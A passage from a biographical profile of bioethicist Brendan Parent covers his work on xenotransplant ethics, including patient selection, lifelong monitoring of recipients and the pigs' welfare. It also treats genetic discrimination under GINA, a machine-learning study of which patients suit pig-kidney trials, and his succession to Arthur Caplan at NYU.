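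The choice of the first patients for pig organs is connected to Parent's earlier work on waiting lists. Gunkel and Miller (2025), in *Xenotransplantation*, recall that four centres had refused a human heart to David Bennett, the first recipient of a pig heart, because of poor adherence to treatment. Someone who struggles with treatment is a particularly risky choice for a pig organ, which requires more immunosuppression and closer monitoring. And if centres turn people away unfairly, as Parent had argued they sometimes do, those people are the most likely to be desperate enough to volunteer for an experiment.

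Gunkel and Miller also object to United Therapeutics' plan to include in its trial patients who are on the waiting list for a human kidney but are more likely to die or go without than to get one within five years. They say nobody can predict this accurately enough, and a volunteer might lose the chance of a better organ. Their objection is weaker if volunteers keep their place on the list, because they could then use a pig kidney until a human one became available. eGenesis, another company developing pig organs, lists among its publications a September 2026 Lancet study whose title describes this use.

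Results have improved since the earliest cases. Gunkel and Miller note that the first four recipients of pig organs died within two months. The New York Times' *Scientists Grow More Hopeful About Ending a Global Organ Shortage* (2025) reports that two patients had each lived for more than six months with a pig kidney, although surgeons had to remove the kidneys and both patients went back to dialysis.

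Towana Looney received a pig kidney at NYU in November 2024 and kept it for over four months before her body rejected it. Parent's NYU Langone Health staff page lists an October 2025 paper in the American Journal of Transplantation, led by Levan. His co-authors include Looney, Montgomery and two men who received pig kidneys in Boston, Timothy Andrews and William Stewart. Patients rarely co-author research on a treatment they were among the first to try. The three patients share authorship with surgeons from the teams that treated them, so the paper can't replace the independent advocate Parent had called for.

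### Monitoring for life

Because of the infection risk, specialists generally expect to monitor recipients for life, but research participants can normally leave at any time without giving a reason. One proposed solution is a "Ulysses contract", in which the recipient promises before surgery to accept lifelong monitoring and gives up the right to stop. The name refers to the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens' song.

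Parent examined the idea with Daniel Hurst, an ethicist at Rowan University, and others in a 2023 article that appears in NYU Langone Health's *Transplant Ethics & Policy Publications & Media*. *Tierorgane für den Menschen* (2025), a German paper on animal organs, quotes Hurst's own view that refusing to let participants leave the monitoring seems to contradict the principles of research ethics.

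The comparison with Ulysses is a little misleading, because he had himself tied up for his own protection, whereas monitoring mainly protects other people. Monitoring is more like quarantine, which a state can impose without a contract, although quarantine responds to a known threat and a recipient may be healthy or no longer have the pig kidney. A recipient also cannot sign for a partner or children, whom doctors may want to test too. Hospitals could let people leave the research while continuing a few infection checks, but someone would still have to decide what to do about a recipient who stopped coming to appointments.

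The rules for pig organ transplants remain unsettled. *Xenotransplantation in Nephrology*, a 2026 review, says it is unclear who will keep the monitoring data, how long they will keep it, and whether a recipient may withdraw. *Gene-edited porcine liver xenotransplantation*, from November 2026, finds no written regulations specifically for solid pig organs. Fovargue's *Governance, regulation and public trust in xenotransplantation* (2026) addresses these problems in *Current Opinion in Organ Transplantation*. The next article in that issue is by Parent and the kidney specialist Benjamin Hippen, and its placement suggests that it is also about xenotransplantation.

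### The pigs

Keeping pigs free of disease is hard on them. Gunkel and Miller describe piglets that workers deliver by caesarean section or take from their mothers at birth, then raise indoors in small groups, with docked tails and clipped teeth. In The Hastings Center's *Involuntary Donation*, Baban, Amano and Moses add that producing one usable donor takes many procedures on many sows. They also point out that the FDA requires tests in other primates before pig organs go into people, and that companies cite trade secrets when asked how they treat their animals.

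Supporters often reply that people already kill pigs for sausages, a worse reason than saving a life. Gunkel and Miller accept the comparison but deny that it justifies xenotransplantation, since a practice can be better than factory farming and still be wrong. Parent doesn't rely on the argument either. He told Kusterbeck that "perhaps we should use xenotransplantation to question the meat industry".

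Gunkel and Miller would rather spend the money on preventing organ failure and increasing human donation. They cite modelling in which presumed consent to donation yields over 17,000 more US transplants a year. Their proposal is a serious alternative for public spending, but companies that invest in pig organs might not put that money into prevention instead. Prevention also comes too late for people already on dialysis, as Gunkel and Miller acknowledge.

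Parent also studies how to replace animals in research. *Brendan Parent, JD*, a Nemours disclosure page from June 2025, lists a United Therapeutics grant for work on the ethics of doing so. The biography on the same page describes his grants as nonprofit and government funded, although United Therapeutics is a company. ScienceDex lists no NIH award to him on the subject between 2024 and 2026.

This work complements research on the recently deceased. Parent and colleagues argue that animals are sometimes poor models for people, and that experimenting on a dead body spares living people and animals. If regulators accepted such studies in place of some primate tests, fewer baboons would die. Companies developing pig organs could also want this change because it would give them more relevant results.

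It fits less well with pig organs as a routine treatment. Animal research aims at a treatment that may not need animals, but every pig kidney transplant requires another pig. Someone could consistently replace baboons in the laboratory and still defend killing pigs for patients by arguing that a kidney saves a life directly and most experiments do not. That person would also have to explain why the pigs' interests count for less once the research is over. Parent has treated this as an open question. Columbia University's *Ethics Grand Rounds* (2025) announced a talk for the month of the New York transplant in which he was to ask what would follow from creating a new industry that breeds animals for medical treatment.

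## Health data, artificial intelligence and the directorship of medical ethics, 2020 to 2026

Parent also studies genetic data, particularly how to balance people's privacy against the value of large datasets to researchers. *Genetic discrimination* (Chapman, Mehta, Parent and Caplan, 2019) addresses the related question of whether employers and health insurers should be free to use genetic test results. The paper grew out of the master's thesis of its lead author, Carolyn Riley Chapman, so it is hard to say how much of the argument is Parent's.

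### What the law forbids

The main federal law is the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA). It bars health insurers from using genetic information to decide whom to cover or what to charge, and employers from using it to decide whom to hire, promote or dismiss. With a few exceptions, employers may not ask for it. Genetic information includes a family history of disease as well as test results. Congress passed the law before genetic discrimination was common, so that fear of losing a job or insurance wouldn't put people off being tested.

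GINA has been most effective at protecting privacy. In a 2015 case, a company called Atlas asked two employees for cheek swabs after someone left feces on its warehouse floor. Their DNA didn't match, and they sued. Atlas argued that GINA covers only information about a person's risk of disease. The court disagreed, and a jury awarded the men $2.25 million.

Chapman and colleagues cite a review of federal court decisions from 2009 to 2018 that found no successful claim of discrimination based on a test result. They take this as a sign that such discrimination is not yet widespread, but acknowledge that the law may not have been fully tested. The evidence is weak either way because, as they also note, discrimination is hard to prove.

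The law doesn't cover life, disability or long-term care insurance, or employers with fewer than 15 workers, who employ at least a tenth of the private-sector workforce. It also stops protecting people once a genetic condition becomes a "manifested disease" under the statute.

In one of the paper's examples, a middle-aged man learns that he carries a gene for early-onset Alzheimer's disease. With only that result, GINA protects him from discrimination by his employer and his health insurer. A brain scan then shows amyloid plaques, the protein deposits associated with the disease. Chapman and colleagues think he would probably now fall outside GINA, and that this could happen before he has noticed any symptoms.

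He still has some protection from other laws. Since 2014 the Affordable Care Act has stopped health insurers from refusing people with existing conditions or charging them more. If his employer dismissed him, he could sue under the Americans with Disabilities Act, arguing that the company had treated him as disabled, but a court might reject that argument. A man with this gene is especially likely to need long-term care insurance. In most states a company selling it could have turned him away even before the scan, because only eight states restricted these insurers' use of genetic information.

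At work, then, he would have been safer without the scan. GINA was supposed to free people from exactly that calculation.

### What better prediction changes

Chapman and colleagues ask whether the ban would still be right if genetic tests were accurate. The ban is often defended on the grounds that the tests don't predict much, because most common diseases, and traits such as athletic ability, depend on many genes and on a person's surroundings. But researchers are getting better at combining the small effects of many genetic variants into a single score, and Chapman and colleagues find it inconsistent to spend heavily on genetic research while assuming that it will never predict anything an employer could use. They reach different conclusions about the ban for jobs and for health insurance.

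They think whether an employer may ethically use genetic information depends mainly on its relevance to the work. They argue that employers already judge applicants by their education and social connections, which people don't fully control, so the fact that nobody chooses their genes isn't a sufficient objection. If a test could predict seizures with certainty, a transport company could ethically refuse to hire someone as a driver, unless treatment or a reasonable adjustment removed the danger. They would consider adding to GINA an exception like the ADA's for workers who pose a "direct threat" to themselves or others.

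They would do so cautiously. People have taken genetic tests on the understanding that employers couldn't use the results, so the authors think only lawmakers should change the rules, after an open debate. They also want any exception to focus on helping people do a job, not on keeping them out of it. One of their own examples fits this aim badly. They say that if two equally qualified people apply to a clinic in an area prone to a serious virus, the clinic should choose the one with genetic resistance, which would keep the other out of the job because of a gene.

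The authors would ban the use of genetic information in health insurance, even though it helps predict what a customer will cost. They believe a just society gives everyone access to health care and spends more on those who need more, as public schools do for children with disabilities. They acknowledge that a libertarian might disagree. In their view, a more accurate test increases insurers' motive to discriminate without making the discrimination more justified.

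About half the US population had health insurance through an employer in 2017, and many companies act as insurers by paying their workers' medical claims directly. About 1.3 percent of the people in employer plans account for almost 20 percent of the spending. A company therefore has a reason to avoid anyone whose genes predict an expensive illness, however well they can do the job. Chapman and colleagues would forbid such discrimination by employers of every size, including the small ones that GINA exempts.

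They also want to keep the privacy rules for workplace wellness programs. These programs may collect genetic information if an employee agrees in writing, but may not pass identifiable results to the employer. A 2017 bill in Congress would have weakened those rules. They say that if an employer learned an employee was at high genetic risk and then laid them off during a slowdown, the employee would struggle to prove why.

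The same objection applies to their safety exception. A bus company that tested drivers for seizure risk would hold genetic information about people whose medical bills it might also be paying. The problem would be smaller if an outside doctor reported only whether each driver was fit to work, but the paper doesn't discuss who should hold the results.

The proposals would help the man with the Alzheimer's gene mainly by preserving the ACA's rules on existing conditions, which were under attack in Congress and the courts when the paper appeared. The authors suggest that universal health insurance might protect people even better. They make no proposal on life, disability or long-term care insurance, though they call the lack of protection for these types of insurance the law's most notable limitation.

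Several years later, legal scholars were still asking Congress to close GINA's loopholes. In *Genetic Privacy*, Ajunwa and Briscoe (2025) make that request and also call for federal guidance on when genetic discrimination violates the ADA, and the man's job could depend on that guidance.

*Genetic discrimination* mentions "big data" only in passing, saying that complete privacy may be unrealistic now that people can be reidentified from genetic data. It does not discuss artificial intelligence.

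### Predicting who should get a pig kidney

Parent came closer to AI in a study of which patients should join the first trials of pig kidney transplants. He wrote it with Montgomery, Barış Ata of the University of Chicago's business school, and two others. The journal Transplantation published it online in April 2025 and in print that September.

The team built a model from US records of kidney patients and donors between October 1987 and September 2021, according to Chicago Booth Review's *One Way to Increase the Supply of Kidneys* (2025). They compared how long a patient could expect to live with and without a pig kidney. A doctor wouldn't offer a kidney expected to give two years of life to someone who could expect five without it. The best candidates were people aged 50 to 65 with diabetes who had waited more than three years for a kidney. Older people with diabetes might benefit too,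 but younger ones are more likely to withstand the surgery and anti-rejection drugs, and to be able to rejoin the waiting list if the pig kidney fails.

Researchers at the same three universities published *A data-driven analysis of patient selection for xenotransplant human clinical trials* in December 2025, apparently as part of the same project. They compared three ways of predicting survival. The Cox model, a standard statistical method, estimates how much each factor, such as age or diabetes, raises the risk of death. The other two use machine learning. A random survival forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, and DeepSurv uses a neural network.

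The researchers assumed that a pig kidney would last two years, based on results in other primates. They looked for patients in clinical equipoise, meaning those who could expect to do at least as well with a pig kidney as by waiting. Using the random survival forest, they found that fewer than 5 percent of patients were in that group, spread across more than 200 transplant centres.

These results bear on Gunkel and Miller's worry that a volunteer might lose the chance of a better organ. Letting volunteers keep their place on the waiting list increased the share of patients in equipoise by at most 1.7 percent. Giving people whose pig kidney had failed the same priority as former living donors increased it by up to 17.9 percent, and putting them at the top of the list increased it by up to 28.5 percent.

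Either kind of priority would make other patients wait longer for a human kidney. Former living donors have priority because they gave up a kidney for someone else. Trial volunteers also take a risk that may help others, but they hope to benefit themselves, so their claim is weaker. Ata told Chicago Booth Review that UNOS would have to change its policy before a trial could offer these incentives.

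The December article also suggests recruiting some patients for whom the transplant falls short of equipoise. They have a high risk of death and little prospect of a human kidney, but would at least be free of dialysis while the pig kidney worked. Some might reasonably accept a shorter expected life in exchange. They would need to understand that trade-off clearly, which is a good reason to provide the independent advocate Parent has asked for.

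This research uses machine learning to answer a question about transplants. Parent now lists among his interests the separate question of how the law should regulate such tools in hospitals.

### Artificial intelligence in his biographies

Two undated biographies list "big data and artificial intelligence in health research" as part of Parent's current work. One accompanies the Alliance's *Setting Up an NRP Program*, and the other is on the National Kidney Foundation's website. Both give his title as assistant professor and director of transplant ethics and policy research, so they were written after his 2020 appointment and before June 2025, when he was an associate professor. The only grants they list are for transplant research.

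His biography on the Nemours page, with disclosures dated 24 June 2025, is the earliest dated one to mention AI funding. It lists him as principal investigator, or lead researcher, on grants that include the study of AI in healthcare. The Hastings Center's *2025 Hastings Center Fellows Are Named* (2025) credits him with directing "millions of grant dollars" for work on transplant research, AI in healthcare and alternatives to animal research.

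That total covers all three subjects, and much of it may come from the NIH grant on NRP, the only award ScienceDex itemizes for him in 2026. None of the biographies gives the AI project's title, funder or dates, or his partners on it, and no results have been found.

On his NYU Langone Health page, Parent describes the subject slightly differently, as the "regulation of big data and artificial intelligence in health care settings". That suggests a move from the use of AI in research to its use in patient care. He lists this among his more recent research, along with the ethics of gender affirmation care.

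According to his biographies, Parent works on AI regulation, but there is no sign of a published paper, talk or press comment by him on the subject. The two presentations listed with his latest Alliance biography are about donor authorization and outreach to Christian communities. His NYU page lists an article he published with Jordan Liebman in the Journal of Medical Ethics in July 2025, but without a title, so its subject is unclear. The AI project may still produce something, since research can take years to reach print.

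### Succeeding Caplan

The Hastings Center, a bioethics research institute, elected Parent as one of 13 new fellows in 2025. It has about 300 fellows, chosen for their contribution to scholarship and public understanding of ethical issues in health and science.

Caplan stepped down as director of NYU's Division of Medical Ethics on 1 December 2025, after 13 years, according to Medical Futility Blog's *Arthur Caplan* (2025). The blog called this a retirement, but NYU still lists him as a professor.

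Parent succeeded him, though the exact date is unclear. An earlier version of Parent's NYU Langone Health page, whose newest paper is from October 2025, lists him as director of the Transplant Ethics and Policy Group. A later version, which includes an article from February 2026, lists him as director of medical ethics. He is still director of transplant ethics and policy research, according to NYU Langone Health's *Section of Medical Ethics Faculty & Staff*.

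The group he took over has also changed its place in the medical school's structure. Caplan founded it in 2012 as a division of what is now the Department of Population Health. It is now a section within that department's Division of Healthcare Delivery Science, according to NYU Langone Health's *Section of Medical Ethics*. The change probably happened around the time Caplan left or soon afterwards, since the announcement of his departure still used the old name. It puts another layer of management above the ethicists, but it is unknown whether it has affected their budget or independence.

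Parent was the division's first Rudin postdoctoral fellow and now directs a staff of 14, including Caplan and his co-author Laura Kimberly. The affiliates include Levan, Chapman and Kenneth Berkowitz, who advised on the ventilator guidelines and later helped test them. Besides transplants, the section studies vaccine policy, reproductive ethics, clinical trial design and end-of-life care. AI is not on its published list of research subjects, although its website promotes a discussion by Caplan of how AI is reshaping health care.

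Parent has also advised organizations whose work his field examines. In the June 2025 Nemours disclosures, he reported consulting for LiveOn NY, which recovers organs in the New York area, and for the company Procure OnDemand, on the ethics of its organ recovery protocols. Five months later, he was attending meetings of the national workgroup on NRP. The disclosures don't show how much either organization paid him or whether the work continued. Such advice can improve practice before regulators act, but it also gives him a financial tie to organizations that national rules may affect.
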